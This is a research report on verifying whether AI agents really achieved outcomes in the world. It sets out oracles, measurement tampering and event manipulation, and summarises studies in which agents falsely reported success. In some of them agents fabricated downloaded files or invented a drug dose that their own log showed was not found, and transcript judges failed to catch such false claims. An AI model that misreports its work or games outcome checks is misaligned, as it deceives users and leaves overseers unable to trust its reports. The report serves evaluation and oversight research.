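# Verifying what AI agents did in the world: oracles, disputes and the gaming of outcome checks

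## The problem: a result the evaluator cannot see

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a language model, that acts to pursue a goal. It can send messages, fill in forms, place orders and move money. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on such systems, distinguishes the model, the software around it (which manages its memory, tools and permissions), the environment it acts on, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. The operator is the person or company that runs the agent and is responsible for it. The evaluator is whoever has to decide whether the agent did its job. The evaluator may be the operator, a customer, an auditor, a company training the model, or another program.

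Evaluators can observe some results directly, but they can't see many others. An off-system outcome is a result that someone sent the agent to bring about outside the systems the evaluator controls, such as a repaired boiler, a delivered parcel or a changed mind. Before anyone rewards the agent or clears it for more work, someone has to establish whether the outcome happened. Blockchains and prediction markets have faced the same problem for about a decade, with money at stake.

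### Inside the test environment and outside it

In a programming task, the agent gets a copy of some buggy code and changes it, and the evaluator runs tests on the result. Everything that matters is on a computer that the evaluator owns and can reset. Benchmark designers make heavy use of this. For example, *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose checker replays a reference solution in the same environment to work out the correct end state.

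Checkers of this kind still go wrong. The same paper tests its audit by planting seven classes of defect in the checker, one at a time; one of them made the checker pass every run. Zhu and Cai add that tests capture only part of what a program should do, and that tests the agent writes can share the agent's mistakes. But an evaluator who suspects a bad check here can read the code, reset the environment and run the task again.

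Once an agent has ordered food from a restaurant, the evaluator cannot reset the restaurant, has no reference solution to replay, and observes only whatever traces come back. *AuditKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit for evaluating models and agents in which a check can return "unknown" or "error" as well as success or failure, and any verdict is treated as relative to the chosen check and the state it observed. For an outcome outside the system, the observed state may be a small part of what matters, and "unknown" will often be the right answer.

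### Two hundred meals

This report uses one invented example throughout. An operator gives an agent $2,000 to have 200 meals delivered to a shelter by 6 pm on Friday. That allows $10 a meal, including delivery. The evaluator is in another city. The agent finds a caterer, places the order, pays, and reports on Friday evening that the job is done.

There are four separate things here:

- The outcome is whether 200 meals reached the shelter by 6 pm.
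- The records are traces of the outcome kept by something other than the agent's own account, such as the caterer's invoice, the card charge, the van's location log or a signature at the shelter door.
- The claim is the agent's message: 200 meals, delivered at 5:40.
- The verdict is the official answer, on which reward, payment or blame depends.

On a good Friday all four agree, which makes it easy to treat them as one thing. Any two of them can come apart.

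| Pair | One way they come apart |
|---|---|
| Outcome and record | The driver marks the order "delivered" from the van, then breaks down on the way. |
| Outcome and claim | The caterer cancels at 4 pm. The agent mistakes the earlier order confirmation for a delivery and reports success. |
| Outcome and verdict | The meals arrive at 5:50, nobody at the shelter signs for them, and the evaluator rules that the delivery failed. |
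| Record and claim | The invoice lists 150 meals. The agent reports 200. |
| Record and verdict | The location log puts the van at the shelter at 6:20. The evaluator never opens the log and passes the job. |
| Claim and verdict | The agent reports that it failed. An automatic check finds that the card payment cleared and marks the job a success. |

The second row describes a false success, a claim of completion for a task the agent did not complete. A real case similar to the meals occurred in 2026, when the company Andon Labs let about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune use Vendo, an agent meant to buy items for conference attendees. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Vendo lost track of several orders under dozens of simultaneous requests, noted purchases it had not made, and then ordered everything the night before. The goods arrived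 barely in time. An evaluator who checked only the final outcome would have passed the run and missed the false notes, while one who read only the notes would have wrongly passed it days earlier, because an agent's notes are part of its claim even when they look like a record.

People who pay for work they cannot watch tend to ask for records. RentAHuman is an online market publicized as a place where AI agents hire people. According to Zhu and Cai, its software interface lets an agent search for workers, post a paid task, accept an applicant, inspect the evidence the worker submits and release the payment. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) counted 303 active listings there on one day in February 2026 and, by Zhu and Cai's account, traced 99 of them to channels meant for software. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings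 from a May 31 snapshot, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Of these, 48.5% required action in the physical world, 37.1% asked for a photo as proof, 30.9% asked for proof of the worker's identity and 10.7% asked for proof of location. Most of the listings carried a label naming a human requester. YeckehZaare studied what requesters ask for, not what workers send back, so the figures don't measure whether a photo of 200 boxes on a table, for example, establishes much.

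Records can also be accurate without settling what happened. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it. The retailer's record shows an order through the user's account, the agent provider's record shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three may be correct, but nothing in them links the charge to that task. The records of the meal order have the same weakness. An invoice for 200 meals, a cleared payment and a van outside the shelter at 5:40 could all be accurate even if half the order was still in the van.

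### What the verdict is for

Evaluators want verdicts for two purposes, and a procedure that is good enough for one may be poor for the other.

A reward shapes what the agent does later. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, developers have the model attempt tasks many times, score each attempt, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. Paying an operator for each completed job has a similar but slower effect. An audit establishes what the agent did in a particular case, so that someone can refund a customer, repair damage, assign blame or decide whether to let the agent continue.

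A check's errors do different harm when it is used to audit an agent than when it is used as a reward to train one. Suppose a check passes every real delivery and also passes 5% of failed ones. In an audit of today's agent, each failure has a 5% chance of being missed. In training, the harm depends on which failures pass. If they are random, a failed delivery earns 0.05 on average and a real one earns 1, so training still favors getting food to the shelter. But if they are all orders from one caterer, whose app logs "delivered" when the van leaves the kitchen, those orders score well whether or not the food arrives. Training can then steer the agent toward that caterer, so that nearly every failure passes the same check.

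Training and audits also differ in cost, speed and scope. Training may need thousands of verdicts, so each has to be cheap and fairly quick. An audit can take weeks and involve phoning the shelter. It can also end in "unknown", whereas a training run has to either score the attempt or discard it. An audit can also cover matters beyond the task as written, such as whether the agent had permission to spend the money or bumped another charity's order to get a slot with the caterer. In practice one verdict often serves both purposes, which gives the party under audit a reason to distort the evidence.

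### Prediction markets, smart contracts and tokens

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on whether an event will happen. Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, calls these event contracts and describes their payoff as binary. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who buys one for 60 cents breaks even on average if the event has a 60% chance, which is why people read the price as a rough probability. A market could list the question "Will 200 meals reach the shelter by 6 pm on Friday?", and after 6 pm somebody would have to declare which side gets the money.

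People trade large sums on prediction markets. The Congressional Research Service puts trading over the year to February 2026 at $39.7 billion on Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, and $36.2 billion on Polymarket, whose largest exchange is offshore. Kalshi has grown steeply since then. *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) reports about $142 billion in trading there in the third quarter of 2026 alone, nearly half of it in parlays, which bundle several bets into one. Trading on politics is smaller. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports $2.7 billion traded on that year's US elections, down from $8.5 billion on those of 2024. These figures are trading volumes, and one contract can change hands many times, so the amount that a single verdict moves is smaller.

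A smart contract automates the payout. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), an introduction from the US standards agency NIST, defines a smart contract as code and data that users deploy on a blockchain network and that the network's computers execute. A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers that is very hard for any one of them to alter unnoticed. A smart contract can hold money and pay it out according to set rules. The operator of the meals agent could lock the $2,000 in a contract that pays the caterer if the food arrives by 6 pm and otherwise refunds the operator, so the caterer would no longer have to trust the operator to pay.

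The contract cannot find out whether the food arrived. Yaga and colleagues explain that every computer running it must reach the same result from the same input, so it can use only data that someone passes into it and cannot look up a web page itself. Sztorc (2017), in the conference talk *The Oracle Problem*, traces this limit to the requirement that every participant be able to verify the ledger's entire history at any moment. A contract that relied on a Google search would not meet that requirement, because nobody can go back and check what Google returned yesterday. Yaga and colleagues give the example of a payment for a physical item, which a network can register, though it cannot determine whether the item shipped without a sensor or a person outside the network.

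Tokens have the same problem. *Blockchain Networks* (Lesavre, Varin and Yaga, 2021) describes a token as a programmable digital asset whose ownership anyone can verify cryptographically. Some tokens represent physical objects. The ledger can establish who owns the token for a crate of oranges, but not whether the crate exists, because, as *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), a book on governance by blockchain, puts it, "oranges grow on trees and are not data structures in a computer."

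All of these arrangements therefore need an oracle, meaning any procedure that turns a fact about the world into a verdict that a contract or program can act on. A temperature sensor, an exchange's staff or a vote among token holders can all be oracles. The oracle problem is that the arrangement is only as trustworthy as its oracle. Williams and Peterson (2019) explain in *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* that a smart contract can check a mathematical claim with certainty but has to rely on somebody's report for a claim about the world. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) points out that the oracle brings back the trust that blockchains exist to remove.

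Somebody would also always gain from a false report. In Sztorc's example, two people bet £500 each on the Brexit referendum, put the money in a shared box and name a third person to break any tie. The loser can afford to bribe that person with up to the full £1,000. With thousands of bettors, there is more to gain from corrupting the verdict. Williams and Peterson count every bet toward that gain, including side bets placed elsewhere and in other currencies, and require that lying cost the people who report the answer more than they could gain from it.

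### What the markets can teach, and where a verdict is open to attack

Prediction markets are an unusual source of evidence because outsiders have money on the verdict, which is seldom true of a benchmark, and because the verdict is public, so anyone can compare it with what happened. US regulators take the risk of manipulation seriously. In a March 2026 advisory, summarized by the Congressional Research Service, their staff told exchanges that event contracts must not be "readily susceptible to manipulation" and that exchanges must monitor trading in real time.

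The comparison with AI agents is imperfect. Williams and Peterson's results cover only facts that are common knowledge, which they describe informally as anything a person with web access could quickly verify. If something happened but is not common knowledge, the correct answer under their definition is "invalid". Unlike the winner of an election, the arrival of 200 meals at a shelter is not common knowledge, since perhaps five people know about it and some of them are being paid. Agents are easier to deal with in another respect, because an agent has an operator who answers for it. Many blockchain users are pseudonymous, which Yaga and colleagues single out as making false data especially hard to deal with. The lessons about incentives probably carry over to agents better than any lesson that depends on a crowd already knowing the answer.

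Someone who wants a false verdict on the meals can attack at four points, and each needs a different defense. A tamper-proof camera at the shelter door, for instance, protects the third point but does little for the others.

- The wording. The instructions call for "200 meals", and the agent sends 200 cereal bars. The dispute is then over what the words cover, and everyone may agree on what arrived.
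- The adjudicator, meaning whoever gives the verdict when people contest the answer. The caterer offers the shelter's manager a share of the $2,000 to confirm a delivery that never came, or the agent talks the evaluator into accepting a weak excuse.
- The reading. Somebody edits the delivery database or submits last week's photo. This is measurement tampering: changing the reading or source that the verdict relies on, without bringing about the outcome.
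- The event. The van unloads 200 proper meals at 5:50, a volunteer signs for them, and at 6:15 the driver loads them up again and leaves. This is event manipulation: bringing about the measured event only to obtain the verdict, when the evaluator meant it to indicate something else, in this case that people at the shelter would eat.

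## How often agents report success that did not happen

A false success is a claim that a task succeeded when it failed, as when the agent mistook an order confirmation for a delivery and reported 200 meals that never came. Researchers have counted false successes in simulated customer service, phone apps, file handling and robot control. Agents claimed success in 3% of failed runs in one setting and over 80% in another, though much of that gap probably comes from differences between the tests.

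### Error or deception

If a caterer cancels and the agent reports the cancellation, the failure is honest. Reporting success instead would be a false success. The agent may have misread the evidence, which is plain error, or it may have recognized the failure and hidden it to mislead the evaluator, which is deliberate deception. The evaluator gets the same false report either way, but clearer error messages would help with plain error and do little about deception.

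In a developer's test of browser agents, an agent running Llama 3.3 had to log in to a website. It logged in, correctly took the "Logout" link as a sign of success, and then clicked the link and logged itself out. Its final report cited the "Login" link, which had reappeared, as proof of a successful login. This looks like plain error, because an agent trying to mislead someone would be unlikely to cite evidence that contradicts its own claim.

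To show deception, a researcher needs evidence that signs of the failure reached the agent, that the agent registered them, and that it could have reported them but didn't. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, come closest. They gave 11 models 200 tasks, each with a planted obstacle such as a broken file reader or a document that did not exist. They define "upward deception" using a function Φ that returns 1 if a task looks complete and 0 if it does not:

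Φ(final report, goal) > Φ(full log, goal)

Since both values are 0 or 1, the inequality holds only when the report looks like success and the log shows failure. Intent doesn't matter, so the agent that logged itself out would count too.

The logs are better evidence of deception than the definition is. When the file reader was broken, the models answered without disclosing the problem in 62.5% of tasks on average. One agent's log contains the line "Dose found: None", but the agent then reported a specific drug dose. When asked to download a document that did not exist, the models wrote their own file and passed it off as the download in 45% of cases, which is hard to explain as a misreading.

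It is less clear that the agents meant to mislead anyone. Many tasks demanded an answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, which left little room to admit failure. When Guo and colleagues dropped that demand for three of the models, unreported failures fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. Telling the same models not to guess and to report problems cut the rate from 64–83% to 25–50%. In a later presentation of the study under the same title, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) also gave agents a dedicated tool for reporting failure. It cut unreported failures from 92.5% to 25% when the file reader was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing.

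So the agents often had the information they needed to report honestly, but did so only when the set-up encouraged it. Guo and colleagues attribute this to training that favors complete-looking answers and to agents treating error messages as minor glitches. A sharper test would hold the evidence fixed and vary what the agent gains from reporting success. If false reports became more common as the gain rose, misreading the evidence could not be the only cause.

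When a mistake makes an agent look worse than it is, that suggests plain error. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents tag each message to a simulated customer with the stage the task had reached. When agents running on the five models that did worst in mid-task gave a wrong tag at that point, they gave a stage they had already passed in 82–90% of cases and reported completion too early in 10–18%. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) score simulated household robots separately on what they did and what they reported, and warn that a wrong final report does not identify an internal cause. That caution applies to nearly all the counts below.

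### Customer service and phone apps

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) has the largest count. It covers 9,876 published runs on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, from eight model families that include GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. After each run, a program compares the end state with the one the task called for. This state check does not rely on what the agent says, and 1,730 runs failed it.

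Advani then searched the agent's closing message in each failed run for two sets of phrases. "Successfully", "has been" and "all set" count as claims of completion, while "I cannot", "transferred to a human" and "shall I proceed" count as honest failure. A run with phrases from both sets, or from neither, counts as ambiguous.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success (% of failures) | Honest failure (% of failures) | Ambiguous (% of failures) |
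|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45 | 38 | 17 |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47 | 28 | 24 |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3 | 79 | 18 |

Across the three domains, 36% of failures (616) were false successes. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

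A human reader agreed with 91.5% of a sample of 200 labels. The phrase search can still mislabel truthful reports, because a run fails if the end state is wrong for any reason. If an agent grants a refund that the airline's policy forbids and truthfully writes that the refund "has been processed", the run fails the state check and is counted as a false success. The 616 false successes therefore probably include some accurate reports of the wrong action.

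Advani's second set of runs doesn't require interpreting phrases. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps for email, payments and shopping, agents end by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field. Advani excluded two agent designs that always write "success" and runs that left the field empty. In 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failed runs (75.8%), the agent wrote "success". The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, all much older than those in the customer-service runs, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents.

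The 3% in telecom stands out, possibly because the simulated customer there can check the state independently, whereas in the airline and retail tasks only the agent can change the database. When an agent announces a repair, the customer may reply that the phone still doesn't work. Advani offers this as a hypothesis, since there is only one such domain, it produced just 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from the others in further ways. Wang and colleagues describe a single run that fits the hypothesis. An agent working on a telecom task with no simulated customer measured a connection speed of 27.5 Mbps, where the task required at least 200, and declared the task done. A proper test would run the same agents on the same tasks with and without the customer.

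### Why transcript judges missed them

A common way to monitor agents is with a transcript judge, a model that reads the log of a run and decides whether the task succeeded. Advani gave 295 of the customer-service runs to five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and used five different sets of instructions.

The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The scores ranged from 0.458 to 0.640. When judges had the full task specification, including the expected actions, no score exceeded 0.632.

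Advani argues that judges took confident closing language as evidence of completion. A false success and an honestly reported failure are both failures, so a good judge should rate them about equally. Three judges that Advani examined rated the honest ones as more likely to have failed, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. A similar gap remained after Advani removed the explicit admissions of failure.

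But the agents' confident language explains at most part of the judges' errors. Deleting the closing message raised the best judge's score only from 0.576 to 0.640. When everything the agent wrote was deleted, leaving just the customer's requests and the tool records, the best score was 0.605. The judges also failed to notice what was missing from the records. These judges are all at least a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

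The AppWorld result is weaker evidence against judges than it looks. Advani reports a best score of 0.537 on AppWorld, where judges were asked whether the agent completed its task. The score measures how well their answers separate false successes from honest failures. Every run in the test had failed, so a perfect judge would always answer "no" and score about 0.5.

Much simpler detectors did better than the judges in customer service. Advani trained classifiers on the words and word pairs in the logs, and they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks absent from the training data. If a person reviews the 10% of runs that look most suspicious, the detector catches 72% of the false successes, while the best judge catches 13%. Half of the runs the detector flags are false alarms.

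On AppWorld the detector scored 0.95, but it too was separating false successes from failures the agent had reported, which the agent's own "success" or "fail" entry already does. The customer-service detector also depends on the vocabulary of its domain. Its AUROC fell to 0.70 or below when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. It recovered with 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain, but someone has to check outcomes to produce those labels.

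### Robots and newer models

In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) connected two coding agents to simulated robot arms. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra. The 30 tasks include solving the Tower of Hanoi and inserting a graphics card. The agents received camera images but never the official result, and had to decide for themselves when they had finished. Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed episodes by claiming it had completed the task, and Codex did so in 70.9% of its own.

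The agents often had evidence that they had failed. Bai and colleagues showed a fresh judge only the final images that the agent had received, and it identified the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. In 69.7% of these cases for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex, the agent had claimed success without looking again. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model starting from a clean context. The judge had pictures of the end state, whereas Advani's had a log, but its detection rates don't measure how many real successes it would have rejected.

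Checking individual movements helped only a little. When the software told agents which grasps and placements had failed, they still claimed completion in 81.2% of failed tasks, down from 87.5%. A robot arm can carry out every movement and still leave the task undone.

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found lower rates on 25 other simulated robot tasks. GPT-6 Astra with Codex falsely claimed success in 3 of 20 failed attempts (15.0%). Claude Opus 5 did so in 13 of 38 (34.2%) with the benchmark's own control software and in 11 of 41 (26.8%) with Claude Code.

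### Why nobody can rank these rates

GPT-6 Astra with Codex was tested in both robot studies, and it claimed success after 70.9% of its failures in one and 15.0% in the other. The second figure is based on only 20 failures, but the gap is too wide to be chance, so most of it must come from differences between the tests.

The studies count different failures. In CodeActionBench, 11 of Claude Opus 5's 38 failed attempts with the benchmark's own software ran into a limit before the agent made any claim. Excluding them, as Advani excluded the silent AppWorld runs, raises the share of failed attempts reported as successes from 34% to 48%. The studies also differ in how agents report. Agents in CodeActionBench were told to end with an explicit true-or-false claim, while customer-service agents write freely and their messages are classified by a phrase search. Guo and colleagues planted an obstacle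 in every task, so their rates describe how agents respond to obstacles, not how often they would meet them in ordinary work.

Even within one study, the share of failures reported as successes can be misleading, because a method with fewer false claims can have a higher share if it also fails less often. Bai and colleagues compared two ways for Claude Code to control the arm, with 90 episodes each. When it issued one action at a time, it failed 38 times and claimed success in 27 of those failures (71%). When it wrote short programs, it failed 22 times and claimed success in 19 (86%).

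### What a claim is worth

An evaluator mostly wants to know how much more likely success is once the agent has claimed it. Let p be the chance of success before the claim, and f the fraction of failures in which the agent claims success anyway. If the agent always claims success when it does succeed, the chance that a claim is true is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If a meals agent delivers 80% of the time and claims success after 3% of its failures, the rate in telecom, its claims of delivery are true 99% of the time. If it claims success after 45% of its failures, as in the airline tasks, 90% of its claims are true, and at 82%, 83% are. If it claims success after every failure, only 80% are true, which is its delivery rate, so the evaluator learns nothing from them.

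The published counts allow the same comparison for real agents. Each row shows how often the agent succeeded and how often its success claims were true.

| Study | Agent | Runs that succeeded | Success claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 73% | 95% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, benchmark's own software | 49% | 73% |
| Bai and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 72% | 78% |
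| Bai and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 70% | 74% |
| Advani | Older models on AppWorld, runs with a "success" or "fail" entry | 24% | 29% |

In the two rows from Bai and colleagues, an agent that claimed success was four to six percentage points more likely to have succeeded than its track record alone would suggest.

Agents' admissions of failure are much more reliable than their claims of success. Across the three agent set-ups for which Lyu and colleagues break down the claims, 40 of 42 explicit admissions were correct. On AppWorld, all 454 were correct. But an agent that has not announced success may still have succeeded. After stripping a formatting wrapper that hid GPT-6 Astra's tags, Wang and colleagues found that it tagged telecom tasks as complete in only 48.1% of its messages after completion. It made almost no errors before completion. One model that Chen and colleagues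 tested achieved the required result in 39.9% of episodes but ended only 17.4% with a correct report, often because it ran out of steps without reporting anything.

Agents also seem more likely to report a failure when it interrupts them. The developer whose agent logged itself out ran two other models on four browser tasks, for a total of 160 runs. The agents never reported a failure, though they failed and reported success in 91 runs. When the developer cut the session halfway through the login task, so that the login page came back, one of the models reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. The developer warns that four tasks and two models are very few, that nobody else has repeated the work, and that the testing software had produced several measurement errors along the way.

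In the meals example, the agent's report of success is useful evidence if the caterer's cancellation would have stopped the agent from continuing, or if the shelter's manager is in the conversation and can contradict it. The report is little help in detecting a delivery that failed after the order went through smoothly. A specific claim is still useful, even if it is no more likely to be true, because it is easier to check. If the agent reports that "the manager signed for 200 meals at 5:40" rather than "all done", the evaluator knows to phone the manager.

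## Checking records instead of reports

An evaluator who can't rely on an agent's report can check what the run left behind. In the customer-service tests, checking the database's final state was enough to verify the outcome because the task was to change the database. When the task is to get 200 meals to a shelter, a database entry is only a record, and its value as evidence depends on who wrote it and how.

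### How a state check works

The evaluator fixes the success condition before the run so that nobody can change it to fit what happened. For the meals, the condition might be that the shelter's log shows at least 200 meals received on Friday by 6 pm. It also helps to run the check once before the agent starts, in case it already passes. If the log still lists last Friday's 200 meals and the check ignores dates, it will pass before anyone has ordered food. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which describes a way of generating practice tasks for agents, runs this kind of advance check on tasks that involve changing something, and revises any whose target already holds.

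The agent needs to know the task, including the deadline, but not which log entry the evaluator will read, since it could then try to produce that entry instead of making the delivery. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of 40 tasks, compares the end state with a hidden answer after the agent finishes. A language model is used only if the program that makes the comparison fails or cannot get the data it needs.

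The evaluator then reads the end state directly, and its findings overrule the agent's claim. In *StateAct*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) built a checker like this for an agent that operates a desktop computer. The checker receives the task and access to the machine, but not the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping. It rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent made. In one run, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The file in the downloads folder contained all 14, but the calendar had saved only 8, so the checker sent the agent back to work.

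Most tasks have several conditions, and whether a run passes can depend on how the check combines them. *Davinci-Tool* scores each condition as 1 or 0 and multiplies the scores, so a single failure fails the task. The evaluator in *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores and counts anything above 0.8 as success. A run that meets five of six conditions therefore passes, even if the one it misses is important, such as a deadline.

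### What a judge gains by looking

Somebody has to write a fixed check for each task, but a model that can inspect the end state might be able to judge tasks without one. Two studies measured how much that access helps. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, collected 516 agent runs on web research, files, databases and office documents. For everything except web research, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the end state, then gave the judging model tools to examine it. Shi, Wu and colleagues did much the same for 321 runs on desktop software, and compared the results with judgments based on screenshots taken before and after each run.

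| Test | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| AJ-Bench (F1) | GPT-5-mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| AJ-Bench (F1) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Interactive Reward Agent (% correct) | GPT-5.5 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| Interactive Reward Agent (% correct) | GPT-5.4 | 76.3 | 85.4 |
| Interactive Reward Agent (% correct) | Qwen3.6-35B | 78.8 | 85.0 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of "success" verdicts that are right and the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes. A judge that called every run a success would score about 67 if half the runs had succeeded.

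On AJ-Bench, tools raised the two judges' scores most on slide decks, by 31 and 25 points, and least on Postgres databases, by 2 and 6. The reason is probably that a log of database commands already shows most of what changed, while a log of clicks doesn't show the finished slide. A stronger model can also make up for a lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 from transcripts alone, higher than GPT-5-mini with tools.

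In the desktop study, GPT-5.5's median judgment took about 15,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) with inspection, up from 3,000 without it. Inspection can also alter what is being checked, because a judge that clicks around in a program can change its settings. After each judge had finished, Shi, Wu and colleagues ran the benchmark's own scripts to establish the true result. They counted 171 successes among the 321 runs when judges had seen only screenshots, but between 152 and 164 when judges had used tools. Imperfect replays may explain some of the difference.

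### When the evidence is missing

A judge may search for evidence and find none. Shi, Wu and colleagues count a condition as met only if the judge finds explicit evidence for it, so a file the judge can't locate lowers the score as much as a file that doesn't exist. When they let Qwen3.6, acting as the judge, explore only through the graphical interface, it rejected many more real successes. They suggest that a judge restricted in this way can wrongly conclude that the agent failed because it didn't find the evidence.

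Finding no trace of damage does not prove that there was none. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) guards against this mistake in 212 coding tasks that each contain a trap. One kind of trap is a software package that secretly sends passwords to an outside server. The agent's log may show only an installation command and a success message, so the checker also reads the receiving server's log, which shows that the passwords arrived.

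If the evidence shows harm, the run counts as compromised, even if the agent later restored everything. If the checker cannot collect the evidence and nothing else establishes harm, the run is "unresolved" and does not count as safe. Before using a checker, Feng and colleagues test it on runs with known outcomes and confirm that missing evidence produces "unresolved" rather than "safe".

They repeat unresolved runs until they have four usable ones for each task. Nobody can rerun Friday's meal delivery, so its evaluator will have to leave some verdicts open. Dropping those cases from the agent's track record would inflate its success rate if failed deliveries leave fewer traces than successful ones. Suppose an agent delivers 80 out of 100 orders, every delivery leaves a record, and half of the 20 failures leave none. Dropping the 10 open cases would raise its success rate from 80% to 89% (80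 out of 90).

### Who wrote the record

A caterer's database can show "delivered" when no meal arrived. Zhu and Cai make a similar point about Agent2Agent, a protocol for handing tasks between agents, where a "completed" status doesn't establish that the person who delegated the task got the outcome they wanted. In *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) list unverifiable outcomes among five constraints on physical work. They found that only 3 of 64 benchmarks for physical tasks explicitly assess whether an agent can verify the outcome.

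Before relying on a record, an evaluator should find out who wrote it, whether the agent could have edited it or influenced its author, and whether it refers to the right object and time. Some records of the meal order satisfy these checks better than others.

| Record | Author | The agent's influence | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card charge | Payment company | Chooses the amount and the moment | A payment, perhaps days before the delivery |
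| Invoice | Caterer, who wants the money | Can ask for different wording | An order |
| "Delivered" in the caterer's app | Driver | May have a login that can edit orders | The right order, but perhaps as the van left the kitchen |
| Location log | Device in the van | Probably none | The van, not its contents |
| Signature at the door | Shelter volunteer | Can tell the volunteer what to expect | Boxes that the volunteer may not have counted |

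An agent with write access can make a record false without intending to. For example, one that can edit orders may mark an order "delivered" while tidying up. Researchers face the same problem in the laboratory. Feng and colleagues run their agents with full administrator rights, and warn that a process with those rights could interfere with monitoring inside the same software container. One of their checks also tests the wrong object. The task is to look up an error count and report it, but the check accepts a receipt for the query without comparing the reported count with the true one.

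### Two records, or one record twice

A second record helps only as far as its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose that when a delivery fails, the caterer's app wrongly shows success 10% of the time, and so does the shelter's log. If the errors are independent, both show success in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of failed deliveries. Now suppose there is an even chance that the log merely copies the app, because a volunteer fills it in from the caterer's notifications. The figure becomes

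0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%

More generally, if each record has error rate e and the chance of copying is c, two records are both wrong at a rate of c × e + (1 − c) × e². Finding out where the log comes from can help more than collecting further records. If e is 10%, ten records with an even chance that all of them copy the app are still all wrong 5% of the time. Two records with a 10% chance of copying are both wrong 1.9% of the time.

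Requiring two records to agree also means rejecting more real deliveries. If each record independently misses 10% of them, an evaluator who requires both will reject 19%.

A checker can make the same mistake as an agent even if it never sees the agent's account of its work. The StateAct checker didn't see that account, yet it passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. Fourteen of these had structural defects it could have caught, such as a file in the wrong place. Most of the rest contained wrong values or faulty reasoning. Yang and colleagues explain that a checker working from the same source as the agent, and reading it the same way, arrives at the same wrong answer. Of the 96 results the checker passed, 28 (29%) were fully correct, barely more than the 28% among all results that reached it. The checker was more useful for sending work back, since the agent's rate of full success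 fell from 26.9% to 23.1% without it.

Zhu and Cai also warn that agreement within a team of agents may add little evidence when the agents are copies of one model with different job titles, because they share training data, tools and sources. The benchmark's own check had the correct answers in advance, so it caught the errors that the StateAct checker missed.

### Asking the outside party directly

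Financial auditors have long dealt with this problem, because the company under audit supplies many of the records they see. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of public companies. It adopted its current standard on confirmation, *AS 2310*, in September 2023, and the standard applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025. Under this standard, an auditor verifying cash that a company keeps at a bank should ask the bank or directly access information that the bank maintains. When asking the bank, the auditor chooses what to confirm, sends the request directly and receives the reply directly, so the company has less chance to intercept or alter either.

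Several of the details would suit an evaluator of agents:

- A blank form, which asks the bank to fill in the balance, may give better evidence than a form that states the balance and asks the bank to agree. The drawback is that fewer recipients may reply.
- The auditor has to consider whether the outside party has a reason to give a misleading answer.
- Silence is weak evidence. A letter that asks for a reply only if something is wrong is not sufficient by itself.
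- A reply from an unexpected address is a sign that somebody may have intercepted the request.

To check the meal delivery, the evaluator would look up the shelter's contact details independently and ask how many meals arrived and when, rather than whether "the 200 meals" came. A phone call would not be enough for an auditor, because an oral reply alone does not count as a reply under the auditing standard.

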